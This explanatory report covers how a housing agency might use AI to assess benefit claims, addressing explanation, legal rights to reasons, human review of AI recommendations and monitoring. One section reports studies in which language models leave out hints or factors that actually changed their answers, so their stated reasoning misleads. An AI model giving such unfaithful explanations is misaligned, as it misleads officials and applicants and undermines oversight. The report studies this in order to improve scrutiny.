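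All the unstated effects of gender and race in the study favoured women and minorities, though the researchers warn that the direction may partly reflect how they varied the applications. Three models also favoured loan applicants who seemed proficient in English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points. If Tool B had an effect of 4.8 points, about 240 of the agency's 5,000 refugee applicants could miss a recommended approval each year because of weak English, and most of the written reasons would not reveal it.

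Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether 12 such models mentioned hints that had changed their answers to multiple-choice questions. Depending on the model, they mentioned the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. Similar tests in 2025 found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In *Lie to Me*, the average was 53.9% when the hint was somebody's opinion about the right answer. In a housing file, an old note calling the applicant "probably ineligible" could likewise change a model's answer without the model mentioning it.

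Young also found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. These figures come from a keyword search, so they are rough. But the gap is large enough that an agency should store the full reasoning where the supplier provides it, not only the final answer that officials see.

Newer models have the problem too. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two other models and found that their explanations omitted some factors that substantially changed their decisions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that in legal work, plausible reasoning can hide a bias the model learned in training.

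*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), however, cites two studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to reach the answer. A model that adds up 12 irregular payslips may well depend on its written steps. It can judge whether a landlord's letter is credible without writing anything down, so its stated reasons for that judgment deserve less trust.

Citations can also be unfaithful, because a model may already have its answer and then attach a passage that happens to fit. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) tested for this by adding a model's own statements to random documents. The model cited those documents in 116 of 936 cases, or 12%. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) reproduces the test and notes that it lacked a control, so the figure is only a rough guide. A citation still helps an official who opens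 the page, but it doesn't prove that the model relied on that page alone.

The reason a model states may differ from what led to its recommendation, and how much this matters depends on the rule. If a household's income is above the limit, the refusal is lawful whatever led the model to recommend it, so an official can just verify the stated reason. But if the decision depends on judgment, a model can generate a plausible reason for either outcome, and two applicants with the same facts may get different results.

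The agency can measure the problem on its own cases. It could take 500 recommended refusals, change the fact cited as the main reason in each explanation, and count how often the recommendation changes. It should expect some refusals to stand even when the explanation was accurate, because an applicant may be ineligible for two reasons. Adding name changes to the earlier rewording tests would also reveal some influences that no explanation mentioned.

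### Home care in Idaho and Arkansas

Two American cases involved Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The systems were fairly simple, but people who lost support still could not find out why.

Idaho used a formula to set annual budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities. In 2011 many budgets fell, and the notices did not explain why. When lawyers asked for the formula, the state called it a trade secret, but a court ordered the state to disclose it. Disclosure showed that the formula was a statistical calculation whose developers had discarded about two-thirds of their records because of errors and gaps. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state's method was so unreliable that it violated due process.

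In 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' judgment about home care with software that sorted people into levels based on a questionnaire. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, and nobody could tell her why. Lawsuits by other recipients later revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly and left out problems related to diabetes. In 2018 a state judge ordered Arkansas to stop using the method, on the narrower ground that the state had adopted it without proper public notice.

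Any competent analyst could have explained either system. In Idaho the obstacle was secrecy, and in Arkansas the staff who dealt with patients did not understand the software. Buying a simpler model would not have solved either problem. The errors also came to light because individuals demanded reasons, which matters for the argument that accuracy alone is enough.

### Is proven accuracy enough?

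*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) reviews a long dispute among philosophers about whether agencies or hospitals may rely on a system that nobody can explain. Alex London argues that they may if it is accurate enough. Doctors have often used effective treatments before anyone understood why they worked, and patients would suffer if hospitals chose a less accurate system because it was easier to explain. Maya Krishnan adds that people can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes between groups, without looking inside the model.

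This is convincing for Tool A, since a visitor can judge a suggestion by opening the page. It is also convincing for Tool B's approvals, because they are right 97% of the time, random checks can confirm that accuracy, and few people want to contest an approval.

It works less well for refusals. A doctor usually finds out when a treatment fails, but the agency usually learns of a wrongful refusal only if the family appeals, which is harder for people who don't know why they were refused. If the agency stops giving reasons, it may lose much of the evidence that its tool is still accurate. Even if 99.9% of Tool B's recommended refusals were right, about 31 eligible households a year would still need a way to show that the tool was wrong about them.

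Others argue that people have a right to reasons even if giving reasons doesn't improve outcomes. Kate Vredenburgh bases this right on a person's ability to speak up for her own interests, which requires knowing how to present a case and challenge a mistake. Seth Lazar argues that officials who hold power over citizens owe them an explanation of how they use it. These arguments apply to Tool B but barely to Tool A, which has no power over anyone as long as it only suggests services.

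The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and argues that high-stakes decisions should use only models that people can read directly. An explanation added to an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that was always right could replace the model. She also argues that readable models are often just as accurate when the data consists of well-defined facts. Buijsman cites four studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

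Rudin's argument applies well to Tool B, because eligibility depends mostly on facts such as income, rent and household size. Suppose a readable version were right 94% of the time instead of 95%, with 500 more errors of each kind. If officials checked every refusal, the extra wrongful approvals would cost 500,000 dollars a year. To justify that cost, the readable version would have to prevent a net total of about 56 wrongful refusals a year that officials would otherwise miss. That is less than 2% of the tool's wrongful refusals, so the readable version would probably be the better choice.

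However, no readable model can interpret a handwritten letter or a photographed lease. A reasonable compromise is to use a language model to extract the facts and then apply written rules to them. The unreadable model then produces only statements such as "the household has four members", which the applicant can confirm or deny.

In a third argument, Buijsman accepts that outcomes matter most but denies that a tool's accuracy determines them. People have to combine the tool's output with their own judgment, and they often do this badly when they have no good reasons to guide them. In a study by Max Schemmer and colleagues, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews got 55.5% right on their own and 53.9% right with advice from an AI that was 86% accurate. They kept their first answer in 72% of cases where the AI disagreed. Officials can also make the opposite mistake and accept too much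 of an AI's advice.

His solution is to let opaque AI help, but not recommend a decision that a person has to explain. He gives the example of an insurer that automates approvals, much as New Zealand's ACC does, and has employees assess the remaining claims without AI. A person therefore makes every refusal and can give reasons for it. For Tool B, this would mean keeping the automatic approvals but not showing officials the recommended refusals.

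If an unaided assessment cost 100 dollars instead of 50, the 31,000 cases would cost an extra 1.55 million dollars a year. The extra spending would pay for itself if it prevented about 170 wrongful refusals that officials would otherwise have accepted, or nearly 6% of the 3,000. That seems achievable but is far from certain, because unaided officials make mistakes too. Their written reasons may also be rationalisations, as London points out about people in general, but an applicant can question an official about those reasons at a hearing.

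Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results after all this, the argument from outcomes no longer counts against it. The housing agency can test this by running its trial both with and without the recommendations.

### Do explanations help people find mistakes?

Buijsman cites several experiments in which the usual explanations, such as feature attributions or statements of what would have changed the result, improved people's decisions little or not at all. People who saw these explanations were also no better at predicting what the system would do with a new case, which suggests that the explanations had not helped them understand it.

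Explanations can make matters worse. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A fluent paragraph of reasons from Tool B could easily have this effect on a tired official.

The more successful experiments used explanations that made the answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with help from an AI. If the AI only names an exit, a person has to solve the maze again to check it, but if it highlights the route, they can quickly see whether the route crosses a wall. People accepted fewer wrong answers to difficult mazes when the route was highlighted.

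In Nicolas Spatola's study using reasoning puzzles, some participants saw only a chatbot's answers and others also saw explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more and kept relying on it after its accuracy fell. The explanations seem to have kept the others more alert, but they may not have the same effect on people deciding benefit claims, which are very different from puzzles.

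For Tool B, the equivalent of the highlighted route is a link from each figure to the page it came from. An official who sees "income: 37,800" next to images of the payslips can check the names on them in seconds. A chart showing that income contributed 35 points would not help the official check those names.

Auditors cannot yet depend on inspecting a model's internal workings as a substitute for testing it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) judged explanations of language models' behaviour by changing the inputs and observing the effect. Tools that inspect internal workings gave no improvement over reading the transcript alone, at least on the small model used for that comparison.

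### Legal duties to explain

Canada's federal rules require more explanation when the stakes are higher. For a Level I system, a department must publish a general explanation of common results. For a system at Level III, such as Tool B, or Level IV, it must give the client an explanation with every decision that denies a benefit or service. The explanation must be in plain language and tell clients how they can challenge the decision, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. Sending it automatically is important because people who don't suspect an error are unlikely to ask for an explanation.

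Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, as a refusal of housing support does, and the person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*). The right still applies when an official signs the decision, so it would apply to Tool B even if officials checked every refusal.

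The wording allows a vague reply, such as "an AI system assessed your income, and an official made the decision". BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The cleaner could not do that without knowing the income figure the agency used.

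It is also unclear when people can start to use the Article 86 right to an explanation. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act as a whole has applied since August 2, 2026, and that the postponement to December 2027 does not mention Article 86. But the postponement covers the rules that define high-risk systems, and the article has little to apply to without them. For systems that public authorities already use, people could have to wait until August 2030.

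The EU's data protection law already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in a case from Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. When she asked for an explanation, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good. Dun & Bradstreet said only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting".

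The Court ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough (the judgment is on BAILII, a free legal database). Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but the Court left the Austrian judges to decide that.

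The words "actually applied" come close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. An agency that asked a language model to write a convincing justification afterwards would probably not meet it. The ruling concerns automated decisions, which under the SCHUFA judgment can include recommendations that officials nearly always follow. If officials nearly always followed Tool B's recommendations, the cleaner could demand to know how the tool arrived at 37,800.

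### Secrecy and the right to reasons

Agencies often object that fraudsters would exploit detailed explanations, and some information does carry that risk. The Dutch benefits model gave weight to whether the rent was divisible by 10. If the office had published that, anyone inventing a rent could have written 401 euros instead of 400. Publishing an income limit carries much less risk, because applicants still have to prove their income.

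The agency should therefore publish the criteria for entitlement and give them in every refusal, but it can withhold the indicators it uses only to choose whom to check, as long as it never refuses anyone because of a flag. Someone who is refused after a check should be told what the official found, and can correct any mistakes without knowing why they were checked. Even during the check, the agency can tell people which records it holds about them, since an error in those records may have caused the flag.

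A good reason to withhold a model's details from the public does not justify withholding them from everyone. The earlier fraud model caught 1,800 claims a year, worth 1.8 million dollars at 1,000 dollars each. If publishing its indicators halved that figure, the agency would lose 900,000 dollars a year, a serious reason not to publish them. Showing them to an auditor or a judge in confidence would cost almost nothing. The British department that withheld details of its benefit-advances model could do the same.

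The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar approach to trade secrets in the Dun & Bradstreet case. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that national law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. Under such a procedure, Idaho could not have withheld its formula simply by calling it a trade secret.

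An agency can avoid much of this trouble in the contract. Canada's directive requires departments that license proprietary software to keep the right to access and test it for audits and court cases, and to let outside experts review it.

### Matching the explanation to the stakes

The table combines these points for the uses the housing agency might consider. Higher-stakes uses need fuller explanations for the person affected and better records for outsiders.

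| Use of AI | Stakes | The person affected gets | The official gets | An auditor or court gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A suggests a service | Low | The answer that prompted the suggestion | Nothing for individual cases | Test results |
| Tool B approves an application | Low for the applicant, moderate for the budget | The amount and the facts used | Full files for a random sample | Scores, tool version and results of the random checks |
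| A model selects a claim for checking | Moderate | The documents to send and the records held | The facts to verify | All indicators and error rates by group, in confidence |
| A language model summarises a file before a decision | High | The summary, with a chance to correct it | A link from each statement to its page | The summary and the original file |
| Tool B recommends refusal under a fixed rule | High | The rule, the facts and their sources, what would have changed the result, and how to appeal | The rule and a link from each fact to its page | The rules as code, the extracted facts and tests of faithfulness |
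| An official refuses after weighing evidence such as a person's credibility | Very high | The official's own reasons and how to appeal | Help finding documents, but no recommended outcome | The official's reasons, the file and a log of what the AI supplied |

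## Making human validation catch errors

Under the cheapest policy for Tool B, officials check its 31,000 recommended refusals a year, but the calculation assumed that they never make mistakes. In practice, officials miss some of a tool's errors and overturn some correct recommendations. Human validation helps applicants only if the errors it removes would have done more harm than the errors it adds. Most laws that require a person in the process do not require anyone to check whether this is so.

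### Where the law requires a person

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. This rule would stop Tool B from approving anyone on its own, even though the tool is best at approvals. GCcollab's *Text changes to the Directive*, the 2024 draft of the later amendments, would also require reviewers to check each recommendation for accuracy and appropriateness, and departments to record overrides and use them to look for faults in the system.

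Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions, except where a law authorises the decision, a contract requires it or the person explicitly consents. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 825 million euros for breaking this rule by automatically deactivating drivers without adequate human review, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber said it would appeal.

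Britain has loosened its version of the rule. Since February 5, 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has allowed most significant decisions to be fully automated, provided the organisation tells people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as fully automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Using sensitive data, such as health records, in these decisions requires explicit consent or a basis in law. This matters for housing support because many applicants mention an illness or disability.

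*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the British regulator, the ICO, gives housing support as an example of a significant decision. The ICO expects the reviewer to consider the relevant facts before the decision takes effect, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the result. The reviewer has to do this in every case, so random checks like those of New Zealand's ACC would not turn Tool B's automatic approvals into human decisions. The agency could still approve people automatically in Britain, but it would have to provide the safeguards.

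Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the safeguards no longer apply once a person is meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome. A family refused by software alone would have a specific right to human intervention, but one refused by an official who followed Tool B's advice would have to rely on ordinary appeals and public law, including the official's duty to make reasonable inquiries.

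Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties start in December 2027, as do the Act's other duties for high-risk uses.

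None of these laws specifies what share of errors reviewers must catch, and organisations may overestimate how well they check. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs. But the ICO questioned 30 employers about recruitment and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

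### When a reviewer adds more errors than they remove

Suppose a tool makes 10,000 recommendations, 5% of them wrong, and reviewers check them all. If the reviewers catch and fix 40% of the errors but wrongly overturn 2% of the correct recommendations, they remove 200 of the 500 errors and add 190 new ones from the 9,500 correct recommendations. The number of errors falls only from 500 to 490.

If the tool is wrong just 1% of the time, the same reviewers make things worse. They fix 40 of 100 errors and create 198, so the total rises to 258. Reviewers reduce the number of errors only if:

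**tool's error rate > share of correct outputs overturned ÷ (share of correct outputs overturned + share of errors caught)**

Here that is 0.02 ÷ 0.42, or about 4.8%. A more accurate tool therefore needs more careful reviewers. If the tool's error rate were 1%, reviewers who overturned 2% of correct recommendations would add more errors than they removed, even if they caught every one of the tool's mistakes.

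The agency puts the cost of a wrongful refusal at 9,000 dollars and that of a wrongful approval at 1,000, but counting errors treats them as equally bad. The table applies these costs to the same reviewers' errors and leaves out the cost of the checks.

| | 10,000 recommended approvals, 5% wrong | 10,000 recommended refusals, 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Total errors | 500 before review, 490 after | 100 before, 258 after |
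| Wrongful approvals | 500 before, 300 after | 0 before, 198 after |
| Wrongful refusals | 0 before, 190 after | 100 before, 60 after |
| Cost of errors | 0.50 million before, 2.01 million after | 0.90 million before, 0.74 million after |

Weighting the errors by the harm they do reverses both conclusions. Checking the approvals slightly reduces the number of errors but quadruples the harm, because the reviewers turn away 190 eligible families. Checking the refusals more than doubles the number of errors but reduces the harm.

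A check also costs 50 dollars, so reviewing 10,000 refusals would cost 500,000 dollars and prevent only 162,000 dollars' worth of harm. With these reviewers, checking refusals becomes worthwhile once about 2% of the refusals are wrong. About 10% of Tool B's refusals are wrong, so the agency should clearly check them.

But if officials catch only 40% of the 3,000 wrongful refusals, 1,800 eligible households still lose their support. The annual cost of accepting Tool B's approvals and checking its refusals then rises from the 3.55 million dollars calculated earlier to about 20.3 million. That is still less than the 29 million it would cost to follow the tool every time. Each extra percentage point of errors caught saves 270,000 dollars a year, so the agency has good reason to spend on better checks.

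Telling officials to be more suspicious is an easy way to catch more errors, though they will probably also overturn more correct refusals. If they caught 60% of the wrongful refusals and overturned 5% of the correct ones, the errors left among the refusals would rise from 2,360 to 2,600, but the total cost would fall to about 15.8 million. Applying the same suspicion to approvals would do great damage.

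### What happened when people checked AI

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws and official guidelines from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, while the rest emphasise an official's discretion or require meaningful human input. Green concludes that most research shows people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. The promise of oversight also makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty tool and then blame junior staff for the tool's mistakes.

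Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before starting. This seems right for Tool B's refusals, since a trial with a few hundred cases could provide much of the evidence.

Some advocates of oversight are more optimistic. In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) state that human oversight improves outcomes and limits bias in public benefits. They cite Green's article for this claim, but it argues nearly the opposite. Their recommendations about time and staffing don't depend on the claim, and they acknowledge that there is little research on what oversight should look like in practice.

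The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to make a decision, as officials do.

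The average also conceals how much the result depended on whether people or the AI were better to begin with. The combination tended to beat both when people were better, but adding a person tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better. An agency should therefore find out which cases its officials decide better than the tool, and concentrate their time on those. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and few involved government officials, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular office.

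### Experiments with officials and other professionals

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were given a prediction about each teacher at a school, from either an algorithm or a human expert, and decided which teacher's contract the school should not renew. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. This is evidence that people don't place special trust in machines, but it doesn't show that they check advice properly, since they could defer too much to both.

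In the second experiment, with 904 members of the public, people followed negative advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that the then-recent childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect might fade.

In an experiment by the European Commission's research centre, about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy were as likely to follow discriminatory recommendations as fair ones. A reviewer who sees one application at a time has little chance of noticing, let alone correcting, a tool's bias against a whole group.

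Research on language models, such as the test with Los Angeles caseworkers described earlier, suggests the same. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed written cases with help from ChatGPT. Doctors who got advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those who got unaltered advice. All of them had already taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which evidently didn't protect them from the bad advice.

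Current models make fewer mistakes than the one in that trial, which helps applicants but doesn't make people any better at finding the mistakes that remain.

### Judges and risk scores

Many American courts give judges a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information that it lacked and reacted less to dramatic details.

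A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a different result. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge a risk assessment did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, but that replacing the judge with the algorithm or a language model would have made them less accurate. Whether a person or a tool decides better evidently depends on the court and the tool.

An override can also serve a purpose that the score doesn't measure. In Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges often departed from the risk scores to treat young defendants more leniently. Young people get high scores partly because of their age, but many judges consider youth a reason for mercy. Their leniency probably made the decisions less accurate as predictions of crime, but it is hard to call it a mistake. The housing agency has to separate overrides that correct a fact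 from those that reflect a different view of the law, because only the first kind belongs in the error count.

### Child protection, jobseekers and unemployment fraud

The most encouraging evidence comes from a child protection trial that measured what happened to real children. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills randomly gave American social workers a risk score for some reports of mistreatment and not others as they decided which to investigate. Hospital admissions for injury fell by about 30% among children whose cases came with the score, and racial gaps in investigations narrowed. Notes from the workers' discussions suggest that they did not simply follow the score. Having it seems to have let them pay more attention to details of the report that it did not cover. Serious injuries are rare, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

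In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused a similar tool to show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that call screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's permission to override it. The screeners had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score made no sense.

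The Polish employment offices mentioned earlier had much less success. Their algorithm used a questionnaire to put each jobseeker into one of three categories, which determined the help available. Staff changed the category in only 0.58% of cases. If the algorithm had been wrong 5% of the time, they would have caught at most 12% of its errors. Nobody measured the real error rate, so the low rate of changes does not prove that staff were careless. But staff reported having too little time and fearing trouble from their supervisors, and some considered the algorithm more objective than themselves. In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the profiling needed a proper basis in statute.

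Michigan's unemployment fraud system allows a rare comparison of fraud decisions made with and without staff. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the software decided 40,195 cases by itself, and a later review found that 85% of the fraud findings were wrong. Staff had some involvement in another 22,589 cases, of which 44% were wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so staff involvement may not explain the whole gap.

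Even on the most generous reading, nearly 10,000 false findings of fraud remained despite human involvement. The system often treated an unanswered questionnaire as evidence of fraud, although many people never saw the questionnaire. An official who accepts that rule can check every file carefully and still reach the wrong result.

### Why the results differ

Reviewers do best when they have information the model lacks. The social workers had the caller's words, and the best judges had relevant facts that the score did not include. An official who sees only the file that Tool B has already processed may have nothing to add, except where the tool misread it. Letting the official phone the applicant could therefore improve the check more than allowing another hour with the same documents.

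Time matters for the same reason, since an official with two minutes cannot open many payslips. Pressure also makes people fall back on habits. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) describes how fraud examiners rely too heavily on a risk score or look for familiar patterns, and argues that agencies should plan for these tendencies instead of treating them as personal failings.

Incentives can push reviewers towards either error. A judge who releases a defendant may end up in the newspapers if that person commits a crime, but few people will hear about a defendant jailed unnecessarily. A housing official who overturns Tool B's refusal may have to justify it to a manager, while one who accepts the refusal can cite the tool as the reason. Because nine in ten of the refusals are right, an official who accepts them all will rarely be caught making a mistake.

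Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Nearly all of them did well when the suggestions were right, but when the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced radiologists gave the right answer about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If officials behave similarly, the share of errors they catch, now 40%, will fall as Tool B improves. The earlier example with a 1% error rate may therefore overestimate how many errors reviewers would catch.

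### Designing the check

The agency can ask officials to record their own decision before they see the tool's. In an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that this and similar ways of slowing people down reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did. Participants disliked the methods that helped them most, so staff may try to bypass them.

People who decide first may also defend their mistakes. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who had to give a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. A third person should therefore review the cases where the official and Tool B still disagree. Making an unaided decision first also takes longer, so the agency might reserve this method for refusals that depend on a judgment, such as whether a landlord's letter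 is credible.

Hiding the score takes fewer resources. An official who sees "3% likely to be eligible" may stop looking, while one who sees only the facts and their sources has to reach a conclusion. The British benefit-advances reviews hide the score and mix in unflagged cases. The main drawback is that officials can no longer tell which cases are difficult for the tool. The agency could use the scores to assign those cases to its most experienced staff without showing anyone the numbers.

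Planting known errors is the best way to test whether officials' checks work. The agency would invent applications with a clear right answer, attach wrong recommendations and mix them into officials' normal work. Airports do something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. If officials caught 40 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate would be roughly 30% to 50%. To measure how often officials overturn correct recommendations, the agency would also need to plant some of those or have experts re-decide a sample of real cases.

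The planted cases may also help officials catch errors, because officials will see errors more often. In a later experiment by Wolfe's team, short bursts of frequent targets with immediate feedback reduced misses. Officials should know that the agency plants cases, and managers should use the results for training before discipline. Otherwise officials may start overturning anything that looks like a test.

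Many systems require officials to give a reason only when they disagree with a recommendation, which makes agreeing the easiest way to finish a case. Also requiring a reason for agreeing removes that advantage. A flight-simulator experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues indirectly supports this, as students who had to account for their accuracy made fewer automation errors. The reason should be specific enough to check, such as which page proves the household's income. A box marked "I have reviewed this file" would add little more than a click, and a paragraph written by the language model would be worse.

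A second reviewer helps less than one might expect. The same group of researchers found that two-person flight crews were no better than individuals at noticing automation errors. Each person may assume that the other has checked. The AI Act nevertheless requires two people to confirm some matches from facial recognition and similar systems, which could help if they work separately. For Tool B, one careful check would probably be a better use of the money.

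Giving officials more time for each check means limiting their caseloads. Checking 31,000 refusals takes about seven full-time officials at 20 minutes per refusal, and about 14 at 40 minutes. Even if the extra time doubled the cost of a check, it would pay for itself if officials caught at least 46% of the wrongful refusals instead of 40%. No study shows that 20 more minutes would achieve this in a housing office, but a trial with planted errors could show whether it does within a few months.

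Officials also need real authority to override the system. Britain's data protection regulator advised in 2019 that reviewers must be confident they will not be penalised for doing so, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). It wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they assessed the case. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), from a technology group for London councils, similarly asks for review that is timely, meaningful and competent. Ranking staff by the number of cases they close will undo most of this, since accepting the recommendation is always faster.

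### Letting AI check the official

An agency can also reverse the roles, so that an official drafts the decision and software checks it. The US Social Security Administration does this for disability benefits, the largest system of its kind in the country. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that lets adjudicators check a draft decision for about 30 kinds of problem. Such a tool might flag a draft that says the applicant cannot stand for long but suggests a job as a security guard.

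This fits the mistakes the agency was finding. Its reviews showed that nearly all errors were inadvertent. Adjudicators had developed shortcuts that usually gave an acceptable result but sometimes skipped a required step. An adjudicator who has forgotten a step can fix the draft quickly after a reminder. If the reminder is wrong, the adjudicator loses a minute and keeps the original decision, although one in a hurry might accept the bad correction.

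The agency could not have bought this system ready-made, because its staff first had to map about 2,000 types of decision, define what a good decision had to contain and collect data on why higher bodies sent cases back. The number of cases each member of the appeals staff completed rose from 94 in 2009 to 161 in 2017, but new targets and a reorganisation caused much of that rise, so it is weak evidence of the AI's effect. The account also comes partly from people who built the system. The system plausibly improves accuracy, but this is less certain than the effect of the child-protection score, which was tested in a randomised trial.

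For housing support, the official would read the application and draft a decision, and the software would then flag that three of the payslips carry another person's name. As in Buijsman's proposal, the official would never see a recommendation to refuse. To save money, the agency could use this method only for the 31,000 applications that Tool B would refuse, plus some that it would approve so that officials could not guess the recommendation.

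### Whether a person should decide even when less accurate

Some people would keep a human decision-maker even if the software made fewer mistakes. One reason is that an official can be held responsible for a decision, and can explain it, apologise for it and lose a job over it. But the official who signs Tool B's refusals may have had no say in buying the tool and little time to question it. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Responsibility would mean more if the senior official who approved the system shared it, as in Canada.

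Another reason is dignity. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be judged by an algorithm, and in a British government survey 91% of adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input. These feelings deserve weight, but a family gains little dignity from an official who spends two minutes on its file and clicks "accept". A conversation with someone who has read the application would show more respect, and the agency could offer one however it reached the decision.

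The principle also harms particular people. If a future version of Tool B wrongly refused 100 eligible households a year and officials working without it wrongly refused 300, insisting on a human decision would deny support to 200 more eligible households a year. Defenders of the principle can reply that we accept other less efficient procedures, such as jury trials, for the sake of fairness. They would still have to explain to those 200 households why an official's involvement mattered more than their homes.

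The argument from discretion is stronger. Laws often leave room for circumstances that nobody foresaw, and officials must treat like cases alike while responding to the person in front of them. Green describes Reuben Binns's view that justice in the individual case needs human judgment where a decision involves ethics or context. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel gives similar guidance to people preparing legislation. Its *Automated decision making* (2025) advises that automation becomes riskier the more a decision requires human cognition, and that a system needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision itself.

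One reply is that discretion also allows arbitrary decisions. Glaze and colleagues note that American disability judges have long differed widely in their decisions for apparently subjective reasons, so the same applicant might win in one courtroom and lose in another. Another legal scholar, Aziz Huq, argues for a right to a well-designed machine decision rather than a general right to a human one.

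Much of this disagreement disappears if the agency separates the questions within a case. Comparing an income of 28,800 dollars with a limit of 30,000 takes no mercy or insight, and a person who gets it wrong doesn't help the applicant. But to decide whether a woman had good reason to leave her last home, the official may need to ask her about it, and she may reasonably want the person who decides to have heard her answer.

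## Monitoring, appeals and stopping the system

The test results for Tool B describe one version of the software, which one group of officials used on one year's applications. The software, the officials or the applications can change after the agency approves the tool, and decisions can get worse without any visible fault.

### What can change after approval

If a large local employer closes, the agency may suddenly receive applications from people with redundancy payments and mortgages, who barely appeared in its test. Rules also change, and software that nobody updates keeps applying the old ones, as happened with the Australian income-support system. A vendor may also replace the model and keep the same name.

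Changes in staff habits are harder to notice. Suppose better checks let officials catch two-thirds of the 3,000 eligible households that Tool B recommends refusing each year, which leaves 1,000 wrongful refusals. After a year of mostly correct recommendations and a growing backlog, officials might catch only a third. Wrongful refusals would double to 2,000, even though the tool worked as before.

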